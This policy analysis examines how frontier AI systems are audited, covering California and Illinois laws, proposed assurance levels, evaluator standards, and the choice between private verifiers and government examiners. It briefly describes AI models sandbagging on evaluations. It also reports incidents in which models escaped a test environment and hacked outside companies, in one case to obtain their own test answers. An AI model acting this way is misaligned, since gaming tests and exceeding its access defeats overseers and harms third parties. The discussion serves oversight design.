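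The bill, sponsored by the nonprofit Fathom, had changed by summer 2026. Under the revised version, a seven-member state commission would have written two tiers of standards, one for compliance with state law and an "advanced" one for systems that went well beyond it. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, liked the advanced tier because it would give careful developers a credible way to show that they exceeded the minimum.

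The Chamber of Commerce argued that a seven-member commission could not have the expertise to oversee standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned of conflicting state standards, citing a proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. Legislators then dropped the commission and both tiers. The Chamber had a fair point about expertise, but without the advanced tier, a developer that hires an IVO gets an assessment from a state-recognised organisation but no state-recognised rating.

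The Assembly committee added the clause on lawsuits in its July amendments, when the bill still included the commission. The clause now applies to an audit "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter". The bill no longer includes a commission to write standards, and the agency only has to identify and consider existing ones while it develops its criteria. Developers and injured people could therefore argue over whether the clause covers a given audit.

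The parties to a lawsuit could also argue over how much weight an audit should carry. The clause makes the fact of an audit relevant, however well the developer did. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but acknowledges that the exact meaning is unclear. An audit could also help the injured person, for example if the auditor had warned of the fault that caused the injury and the developer had done nothing. A developer that expects a poor result may prefer not to commission an audit, which SB 813 expressly allows.

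### AB 1405's separate register

AB 1405 covers more auditors than SB 813 but requires less of them. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The bill defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

The mandatory register would probably cover an audit of whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework, as SB 53 requires. It probably would not cover a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, unless the test formed part of a compliance audit. Some of the most demanding technical work on AI safety may therefore stay outside the register.

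An auditor that applies must provide basic information about its business, list the California laws under which it conducts audits, and describe its services in no more than 500 words. It must also file its standard operating procedure, with references to the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy or reliability of its methods. It may redact trade secrets. Customers could compare auditors' filings, but applicants do not have to pass an examination, and the agency does not have to check whether their methods work.

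The rules on independence have more substance. A registered auditor:

- may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement
- may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed for the client
- may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

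Individual auditors may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. Reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself count as a conflict.

Earlier versions of the bill would also have stopped auditors from joining a client within 12 months of completing its audit. The final law has no such waiting period, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job with a company right after signing a favourable report on it. This gap is significant because AI companies pay well and recruit from the same small pool of specialists. The agency could close it by using its power to adopt further professional standards.

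Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's standards. This makes sense for independence, because accountants already have detailed rules on it. But the exemption also covers the requirement that an audit team have the knowledge and skills for the job, and an accountant's licence is little evidence that someone understands a large language model.

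An audit report must state the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and suggest ways to fix each deficiency where appropriate. It must also disclose any gaps in the auditor's access, which makes it harder for a developer to present a narrow audit as a complete one. The report goes to the client, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

Supervision depends on complaints. Members of the public, including the auditor's own staff, can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the auditor may not punish employees who do so. The agency may then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can refer the case to the Attorney General and, after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, remove the auditor from the register. The law does not provide for routine visits like the annual ones accreditation bodies make. The client is often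 the only outsider who sees the report and rarely complains that its auditor was too lenient, so the agency will depend heavily on whistleblowers.

### The deadlines

Newsom brought several deadlines forward with an executive order on 18 September. Mondaq's account of the two laws gives both May and December 2027 for the opening of the register. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) confirms that the date is December.

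| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes the criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency sets up the register of AI auditors and begins registering them | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered auditors must stop conducting covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Auditors should therefore have 13 months in which they can register but do not yet have to. As of December 2026, no organisation can hold a designation under SB 813 because the criteria do not exist yet. They must be published by 1 May, but neither the law nor the order sets a date for the first designation.

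Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January 2027 and could change the order. The later dates in the two laws would still apply unless the legislature amended them.

### The November recommendations

The order also told the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts on stronger laws, including whether large frontier developers should have to host IVOs inside their laboratories for periodic audits. Evaluators on site could see problems earlier, but might find it harder to criticise people they work beside. Another option was to have IVOs verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already file.

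Recent incidents had made these questions urgent. The order cites apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and AI agents that hacked companies, sometimes undetected for months.

Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November, ten weeks after signing SB 813. They would replace much of the law's voluntary approach. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout model training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. IVOs would need licences, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or technical expertise, CalMatters reports. The experts also want California to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose who assesses them.

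One of the four experts was Gillian Hadfield, who had proposed licensed private regulators with Jack Clark in 2019. Their plan would have judged these regulators by results. The grounds for revocation that CalMatters describes are closer to those an accreditation body would use, which suggests that even supporters of licensing recognize that results are hard to measure when the harm is a rare catastrophe.

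The experts also propose funding CalCompute, a public cloud computing project, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This would be a bad idea under a voluntary scheme, because it would discourage audits, which the state wants more of. It would do less damage if audits were compulsory, though taxing safety work would still be an odd way to fund public computing.

All of this concerns catastrophic risk, but the experts argue that a system of credentialed auditors for such risks would later make it easier to evaluate models for other harms, such as discrimination. The licensing office and conflict-of-interest rules could probably serve both purposes. The technical skills would carry over less well, since a specialist in biological weapons has no particular ability to detect bias in hiring software.

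The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but CalMatters reports no similar promise on licensing auditors. Federal legislation would be more likely to block a state mandate than SB 813, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from placing new outside-audit requirements on developers.

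If California moves to licensing, the agency could turn the SB 813 criteria due in May 2027 into conditions for a licence. The first applications would show whether enough organisations can meet them. A mandate that began before then would depend on a supply of qualified evaluators that nobody has yet counted.

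## The case for building an auditing profession first

Perhaps a few hundred people in the world assess the safety of frontier AI full time, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a proposal for how outside auditors should examine the leading developers. If that estimate is roughly right, a government that began licensing or designating certifiers now would have very few to choose from.

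Some experts want to build an auditing profession before governments rely on official recognition. A licence shows that a firm meets certain criteria, but it can't supply trained auditors, methods that two auditors would apply in the same way, or developers willing to give auditors access to their systems. Without these, an authority can either approve weak firms under lenient criteria or set strict criteria that almost no firm meets.

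Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, worked at OpenAI for seven years. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits and works on standards for them. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff. Its donors include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the AIUC-1 standard, and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage's co-authors include people from evaluation nonprofits and from UL Solutions, a large testing company. Some of these organisations would get more work if audits became common, so the paper is not neutral about the need for them, but it describes what such an audit would involve in unusual detail.

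### Who could do the work now

Specialist AI evaluators are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models can act on their own, at about 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, at about 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but it is a government body and does not sell audits. Private evaluators rely partly on donations, which Tech Policy Press described in 2025 as unpredictable and too small to support a larger field. An evaluator funded this way can't easily hire 20 people in the hope that a law will bring clients two years later.

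Accounting firms have the staff and expertise to check an organisation against a set of controls. James and Chase Malackowski argue in a Korea Times op-ed that these firms can hire AI specialists but will struggle to fit their work into an audit method that meets the profession's rules. The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company that could compete for the same clients. Their point is still reasonable, because an accountant who signs an audit opinion has to be able to defend the evidence, and evidence from model evaluations is often hard to interpret.

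Testing firms such as UL Solutions and BSI have laboratories and long experience with accreditation. But BSI's new assessment for language models covers finished applications, and judging whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon is a very different task. Security testers are also well established, though few have experience with problems particular to AI, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

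Brundage and colleagues expect these firms to work in teams. An accounting firm might lead an audit and hire METR to test the model and a security firm to examine the data centre. The lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit. This could work fairly soon, but a lead auditor that doesn't understand its subcontractors' tests can do little more than pass on their conclusions.

Access is a harder problem than staff. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access any customer gets, so they could send a model questions and read its answers. A few could test models before release, usually for a few weeks at most and often for days. Some developers updated a model during an evaluation, which made the earlier results useless. Developers also often declined to promise to keep an evaluator's questions out of training, and a model trained on those questions can do well on them without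 being any safer.

Access may have improved since. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents. But evaluators still had no uniform rules, and the developers still held most of the power.

Developers have good reason to be cautious, since an auditor with deep access could leak a model's weights or have them stolen. Buyers in company takeovers solve a similar problem by examining the seller's secrets in a closed "clean room". AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises or on locked-down computers. The arrangement should also stop the developer from watching the tests, since a developer that saw them could train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that protects both sides, but only on small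 systems that were not in commercial use.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show readers of an audit how much the auditor had to take on trust. The levels range from Level 1, where the auditor mostly believes what the developer says, to Level 4, where the auditor assumes that the developer may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Time | Access to models | Access to the company | Rough cost |
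|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Can query several versions, see their written reasoning and switch filters on and off | Some documents and key staff, mainly concerning the audited system | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Can see some of the model's internal workings, remove all safeguards and sample the training logs | Safety arguments, decision records, past incidents and staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
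| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Any system, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | As Level 3, with tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware | Several independent audit teams and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose guesses. They recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first Level 1 audits. They expected Level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect secrets. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and Level 4 late that year, but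 only with a lot of early investment.

An audit at any level would look beyond a single model, because a certificate for one model can be accurate and still mislead. The developer may use a more dangerous model internally, or connect the certified model to new tools a week after the audit. It may also protect its public service but secure its weights poorly, so a thief could run the model without safeguards. These examples are a serious objection to extending ordinary product certification to frontier models. A scheme that certified models one at a time would need a separate check on the company.

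Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to lapse when the facts behind them change. Each certificate would name the model version, its safeguards and how customers access it, and the auditor would review or downgrade the certificate after a material change. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, return on a fixed yearly schedule. Nobody has agreed how large a change to a model should trigger a new review, so for now an auditor and a developer would have to set the threshold in their contract.

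### What an auditor could conclude

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is very good at programming, and its customers want to know whether criminals could use it for cyberattacks.

A Level 1 auditor might spend three weeks running its own hacking tests on several versions of the model, with the filters on and off. It could then report that it found no evidence, in that time and with that access, that the model reliably helps with new kinds of attack. That is useful because the auditor would probably catch a model that failed badly. But the auditor could not say that the model lacks the ability, because better prompts might have brought it out, or the model might have deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The auditor would also have to trust the developer's account of its other models.

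At Level 2 the auditor would repeat some of the developer's own tests and use its access to the model's internal workings to look for sandbagging. It would check that the tested model was the same as the one on sale. It would also read the records of the release decision and ask staff how managers had really made it. The auditor could then report that the developer's results held up and that it had followed its own release rules. If the developer had published only its most favourable tests, the auditor would have a good chance of noticing.

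Even so, a Level 2 auditor could miss a second model the developer had trained in secret. To rule that out, a Level 3 auditor would track the developer's use of computing power and look for large amounts the developer couldn't explain. A developer could still defeat this by tampering with the monitoring equipment, so Level 4 adds checks on the hardware itself.

None of these audits would settle whether the model is safe enough to release. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards for an auditor to apply and mostly require developers to have a policy of some kind.

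### Rules for the auditors

Under the proposal, a lead auditor could not own shares in the developer, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any they held. Banning shareholding for the whole team would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, because they have worked for the developers and been paid partly in shares. A waiting period would apply to moves between auditors and developers in both directions, but someone who had recently left a developer could still do narrow technical work under a lead auditor.

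An auditor should also avoid depending heavily on one client. Rules in other fields often raise concerns when a single client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. With so few frontier developers, a specialist auditor could hardly stay below that, and Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. At Level 3, the developer could no longer pay the auditor directly.

Individual auditors would earn a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity. Firms would gain accreditation based on their qualified staff and quality controls. People without the qualification could still do technical analysis. The paper suggests training academics and graduate students for this work. This is probably the fastest way to find more people, because universities have many researchers with the right technical skills and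 no stake in a developer.

An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the audit firms. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at Enron. It would write standards, subject to government approval, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. It might have a second auditor repeat an audit to check the result. Several governments could share the power to appoint its board, so that none controlled it alone.

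Brundage and colleagues call for accredited auditors from Level 2 upwards, so they expect accreditation and the profession to grow together. The paper therefore supports delaying accreditation less than it may first appear to. Their main objection to the existing system concerns what auditors must know. ISO/IEC 42006 requires an individual auditor to have one year of work experience related to AI, while a biosecurity endorsement would require knowledge of biosecurity risks.

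### Illinois's audits and the White House Accord

Illinois has mandated AI safety audits without waiting for an auditing profession to develop. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety duties. California and New York have similar safety laws for frontier developers, but neither requires an audit.

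The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets few requirements for who may be an auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A firm that had once hired a suitable consultant could argue that it qualified. There is no licence, examination or register, and the developer chooses the auditor.

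An auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants already use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean their rules for auditing financial statements. The law does not specify whether it means those rules or some future equivalent for AI, and accounting firms may well argue that it means the accounting rules.

In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, since the usual auditors lack knowledge of AI safety and many AI safety researchers lack audit experience. It advises developers to start looking for auditors now. The Malackowskis go further, but they overstate the law when they say it forbids the research relationships many evaluators have with developers. The law bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each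 other, but allows ordinary payment that doesn't depend on the result. It has no waiting period for former employees, although the auditor must disclose its team's conflicts of interest in the report.

Illinois is stronger on access and publication. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, whereas California's law on registered auditors doesn't require publication.

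An Illinois audit looks most like the part of Level 2 that concerns the company. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its frontier AI framework and keeps its other promises. The law doesn't require the auditor to test a model or judge the quality of the framework. An accounting firm with a few AI specialists might be adequate for that limited job by 2028, provided nobody treats its report as proof that the models are safe. The FRONTIER Act could stop the audits before they began if Congress passed it as introduced.

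The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 asks for less detail still. Donald Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. As the National Law Review describes it, each company commits to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
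- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls and monitoring
- an independent committee of the board that reads the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

The commitment is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page text names no auditor, sets no qualifications or test methods, and does not require companies to publish the results. It says the steps might later become law. Until then, the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If auditors have no standards of their own by the time those meetings produce results, they may end up using ones their clients wrote. This is a good reason to organise the profession quickly, whatever governments decide about licences.

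### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have begun to organise. Eight groups, including METR, AVERI and the research organisation RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, responds to calls from the heads of several AI companies for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. It had more than 200 signatories by October, including the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

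The letter asks every frontier developer to admit several evaluation organisations with different kinds of expertise. It says evaluators should control what they publish and be open about their methods, their findings and the access they had. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. The signatories also want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own safety staff, which would go well beyond Level 1.

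The forum had already published a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It bars payment that depends on the findings and lets evaluators choose their methods. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Reports should include who carried out the evaluation, what it covered, and how the developer limited access or publication. A government could use AEF-1 as a starting point for its own criteria, but the standard covers the conditions of an evaluation, so meeting it would not show that the evaluators were competent.

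AEF-1 also has gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer, used to consult for it, or have a job offer from it. Evaluators must disclose that a competitor owns them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman is harsh about the forum, whose members he considers too close to the industry. On employment, though, California has already adopted stricter rules for its registered auditors. A profession that wants governments to trust its own rules should at least match California's.

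Shared methods are further behind. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on automated evaluations. But the institutes have not settled some basic matters, and the AI Security Institute's open questions include what evaluators should measure first, how much they should reveal about their methods and how flexible a report template should be. Until evaluators agree on a report format, customers will find it hard to compare two audits, even if both are good.

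### Certifying people or firms

The British government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025, compared certifying professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting firms. The government favoured starting with professionals, because accreditation depends on agreed standards and AI assurance had few. It planned to bring together professional, standards and assurance bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills an assurer needs and work out what information developers should share. It also promised £11 million for research into new assurance methods.

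Certifying individual auditors makes it possible to test their knowledge directly, by examination. Auditors keep the qualification when they change employers, so it would be useful to a small nonprofit as well as a large accounting firm. But the firm decides how long to spend on an audit, which clients to accept and whether to report an unwelcome finding, and a well-qualified employee may have little influence over these decisions, so rules for firms are still necessary to protect the auditor's independence.

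Accreditation of firms then went ahead in the one area where a standard existed. UKAS accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001 two months after the roadmap appeared. The two approaches can also be combined. UKAS could use ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, to accredit an organisation that examined AI auditors, and it would not need a new legal power to do so.

### Whether recognition has to wait

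The Malackowskis see a fixed order in history: someone invents a way to measure a new technology, a profession forms around the measurement, and only then does the market trust the technology. For example, Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings. But their example from finance suggests a different order. They describe the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 as building a profession around company accounts, so in that case the law came early and helped create the auditors it depended on.

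An August commentary in Fortune (2026) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification and draw in engineers, security researchers, auditors and eventually insurers. This is plausible because good evaluators have well-paid alternatives, and few will retrain for work that no one is required to buy.

Demand for audits can also grow too fast. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking auditors for more than they can deliver encourages them to cut corners. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Firms that learned to audit by producing minimal reports for such clients would be a poor basis for a profession.

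How long governments should wait depends on the kind of audit they want. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors could probably cover most frontier developers at the lower levels by drawing on academics and existing firms, but could not meet demand for the highest levels. That supports requiring basic audits soon and stricter ones later, with each report stating its level. Governments could begin with their own purchases, for example by requiring a Level 2 audit before a hospital or defence ministry buys a frontier system. Auditors would gain paying clients, and officials would learn whether enough auditors could do the work before imposing the requirement on the whole industry.

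## The case against relying on private certifiers

Sceptics of private certification expect even a well-qualified certifier to go easy on the company that hired it, so training more auditors would not satisfy them. They also worry that government recognition would make a weak assessment look reliable. Some want government staff to examine frontier developers directly, as they already examine large banks and nuclear power stations.

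### Scholl's argument

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst who studied the economics of AI for a doctorate at RAND, wrote *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* in response to an article by Andrew Freedman of Fathom. Freedman had argued that licensed verifiers, working to government standards, could separate the facts about a model from the political decision about what to do.

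Scholl expects competition for clients to drive verifiers to do only the legal minimum and compete on speed and price. Suppose one verifier wants three months to assess a developer, another can finish in three weeks, and both meet the government's minimum requirements. A developer racing a rival will pick the faster one, and the slower firm will have to cut its testing or lose the next client too.

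In many markets, customers push for strict standards. People who buy a building want strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down. But a company that buys an AI model would suffer little of the harm from a catastrophe. Scholl thinks some buyers might even prefer a lightly checked model, because they would assume the developer had concentrated on features.

Penalties are a weak deterrent because the verifier earns its fee now, while a mistake may take years to surface. According to Scholl, the credit rating agencies that approved bad mortgage securities before 2008 paid penalties about a decade later, and never enough to threaten their survival. An accounting firm that had audited FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid only $745,000. Governments also hesitate to destroy a large accounting firm when few others could replace it, and they could become similarly reluctant to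 destroy a large AI verifier.

The rating agencies also had government certification, which is why Scholl warns of a false sense of safety. People who would discount a report that a developer paid for may trust it once the verifier holds a federal licence.

Scholl criticized a voluntary scheme that developers join to gain some protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would instead make participation mandatory for the largest developers, give them no such protection, and send each report to officials and the developer at the same time. These are improvements, but the developer would still choose its verifier. Mandatory participation could even make the problem worse, since a developer that gains nothing from a thorough assessment has more reason to buy a cheap one.

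Officials could stop developers from shopping around by assigning verifiers at random. Scholl objects that verifiers would then have no competitive reason to improve their methods, but officials could create one by giving more work to verifiers whose findings held up when somebody else repeated the tests.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in the updated *Regulatory Markets*, argue that licensing can prevent a race to the bottom. Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because any that failed to achieve the outcomes the government sets would risk losing its licence. They accept that this works only if the government has the expertise to judge those outcomes. For biological weapons, they suggest a panel of experts to decide whether a testing firm's work justifies high confidence that a model can withstand the best available attacks. Such a panel could catch a lax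 verifier, but its members would need much the same skills as the verifier's staff, so the government would still need assessment expertise even if it no longer did every assessment itself.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* partly concedes Scholl's point. It accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary assessments better than the compulsory ones Fathom wants for catastrophic risks, and leaves open whether there should be only one verifier. Yet in July Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers to carry out those compulsory assessments.

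### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Some critics would object even to a perfectly honest verifier. They think a private firm has no right to decide how much catastrophic risk the public should bear, because voters have no say over it and can't remove it as they could a government.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, designed its plan for federal oversight around this objection. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) treats whether a developer follows its own safety framework as a technical question, which officials could eventually hand to private firms. Whether the framework is good enough is a policy judgement, and under the plan it "is never delegated".

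Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that how to trade innovation against safety is a choice about values that only an accountable government can make.

The disagreement is about how precisely the government has to define the outcome that verifiers check. A verifier can measure an accident rate. But the FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, would in effect let each verifier decide how much danger the public should accept, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements settled that first. The objection is therefore stronger against the bill's definition than against private verification in general.

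Scholl doubts that anyone can keep facts and politics apart, citing vaccines, which are safe but still politically contested. The same doubt applies to government examiners, because a president who disliked their findings could press them to pass one company's model or hold up another's. ARI complained in August 2026 that the Trump administration was already regularly preventing model releases without specifying its criteria.

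### Trade secrets

The industry has a separate objection about confidentiality. NetChoice, a technology trade association, called the June draft of the federal bill "a great start" but warned that its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could endanger trade secrets and private records.

NetChoice's worry is reasonable, even though the group represents technology companies. A verifier with several clients would learn each one's secrets, and its employees might later join a client's rival. Hackers who couldn't break into a developer's network might find it easier to break into the verifier's.

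Replacing private verifiers with government staff would not remove the security risk, because the staff would need at least as much access. Wills acknowledges in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that this access could make them a target for hackers. Working on the developer's premises would reduce the risk for both public examiners and private auditors.

### Examination by government staff

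LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes private verifiers but proposes mandatory liability insurance rather than government examiners, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by being too lenient. But insurers would still need someone to assess the models. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that insurers now have no trusted outside source for judging catastrophic risk.

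ARI models direct examination on the Federal Reserve's supervision of America's largest banks. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on LessWrong, explains how this works. In 2014 the Fed had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. They spent most of their time on reports that the banks filed daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. They also met regularly with people throughout the bank, from directors to specialists, and could ask how a manager had become comfortable with a particular decision. They mainly judged how well the bank managed its risks, but they examined its data directly when a question was important enough or the bank's account seemed misleading.

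Examiners don't have to work inside the company they examine. American nuclear inspectors have offices at power plants because the dangers there are physical, but British bank supervisors tend to work outside the banks they supervise.

This kind of supervision is expensive, so it is practical only for a few companies. The essay counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier. At the Fed's 2014 ratio, five developers would need 75 to 100 examiners. The essay acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with banks, which is that bank and nuclear regulators have widely accepted measures of risk and AI examiners do not.

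In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American. Government bodies did more of the work themselves where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive, as in aviation safety. Private firms did most of the work in accounting and in approving radio devices. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies be directly involved in the deepest tests for critical risks, while private firms handle most governance and security audits under public oversight. The study recorded who did the audits but did not measure how well the audits worked.

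They estimate that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public staff for AI audits. They reached this rough figure by scaling the staff of existing regulators to the size of the AI industry, which gives 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. They used industry revenue of $25 billion, so the same method would give much larger numbers today, although there are still only a handful of frontier developers.

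The American AI safety institute is far from ready for this work.

| | What examiners would need | What the American institute has in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Authority to demand documents, question any employee, order changes and delay a release | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Staff | Probably hundreds of people, most of them technical | $10 million a year and no permanent leader |
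| Access | Unreleased and internal models, their inner workings, logs and safety records | Whatever each developer agrees to provide |

If each examiner cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, 200 would cost $60 million, six times the centre's present budget. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the June draft that without federal staff to enforce the rules, "it's just words on paper" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Britain's institute comes closer to having 200 staff, but it is not an inspectorate.

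Congress would have to grant the powers. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued in May that the administration had no authority to require vetting of frontier models. Wills suggests a law that bars developers from training models with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. ARI would add an emergency power to halt development or recall a model, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

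ARI would allow private verifiers at a later stage. Government staff would do all the examinations at first. Once officials had certified that there were enough accredited verifiers for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, each developer would face two examinations for that risk, one by the government and one by a verifier of its choice. Later, a second verifier, assigned by officials, could take over most of the government's part. Government staff would always keep a share of the work to stay skilled enough to check the verifiers. This order is sensible because the government would learn what a good examination looks like before it had to judge anyone else's.

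### Talent, speed and capture

Freedman's main objection to direct examination is that governments can't keep up. Hadfield and Freedman argue that developers hold most of the technical knowledge and work in cycles of weeks or months, while regulators take years. They add that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have much of the expertise needed for verification.

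The argument about speed is convincing for written rules but weaker for examiners, who can ask a new question without waiting for a new regulation. The argument about talent is also weaker than it seems, since Britain's institute has more technical staff than METR and Apollo Research have employees. Government pay is an obstacle in the United States, though Congress could give examiners the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, as ARI suggests.

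Freedman and Hadfield also cite security failures that came to light in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to their own test. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. These incidents are good evidence that developers need outside scrutiny, but not that it should come from private verifiers rather than public examiners. Anthropic could not have reported break-ins it didn't know about, so either kind of assessor would have had to search the logs to find them.

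Companies can capture public inspectors too. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, which supports supervision, identifies capture as a problem that supervision tends to make worse. Examiners may hope for a better-paid job at the company they supervise, or come to share its outlook after years of meetings. They also have wide discretion and do much of their work in confidence, so outsiders may not notice if they become lenient.

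The essay's remedies, taken from Wills, include moving examiners to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. The waiting period could make AI specialists harder to recruit, because they may turn down a government job that rules out much better-paid work for years afterwards.

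The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, fears that a government checkpoint would protect established companies from competitors and create false confidence. Scholl's warning about official badges therefore also applies to public examiners. The public might trust a pass from a government examiner even more than a licensed verifier's report.

### What evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is about facts, but there is little evidence yet. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. Governments could collect evidence as they begin.

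| Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Do developers choose lenient verifiers? | Results from a verifier the developer chose and one that officials assigned, working separately on the same model |
| Can governments hire and keep good examiners? | Unfilled posts, departures to developers, and how many deliberately planted faults the examiners find |
| Are public examiners slower? | The time that public and private teams take over the same task |
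| Do examinations expose trade secrets? | Confirmed leaks and thefts from public and private examiners |
| Do examiners become lenient over time? | Whether a new examiner finds problems that the previous one had missed or excused |

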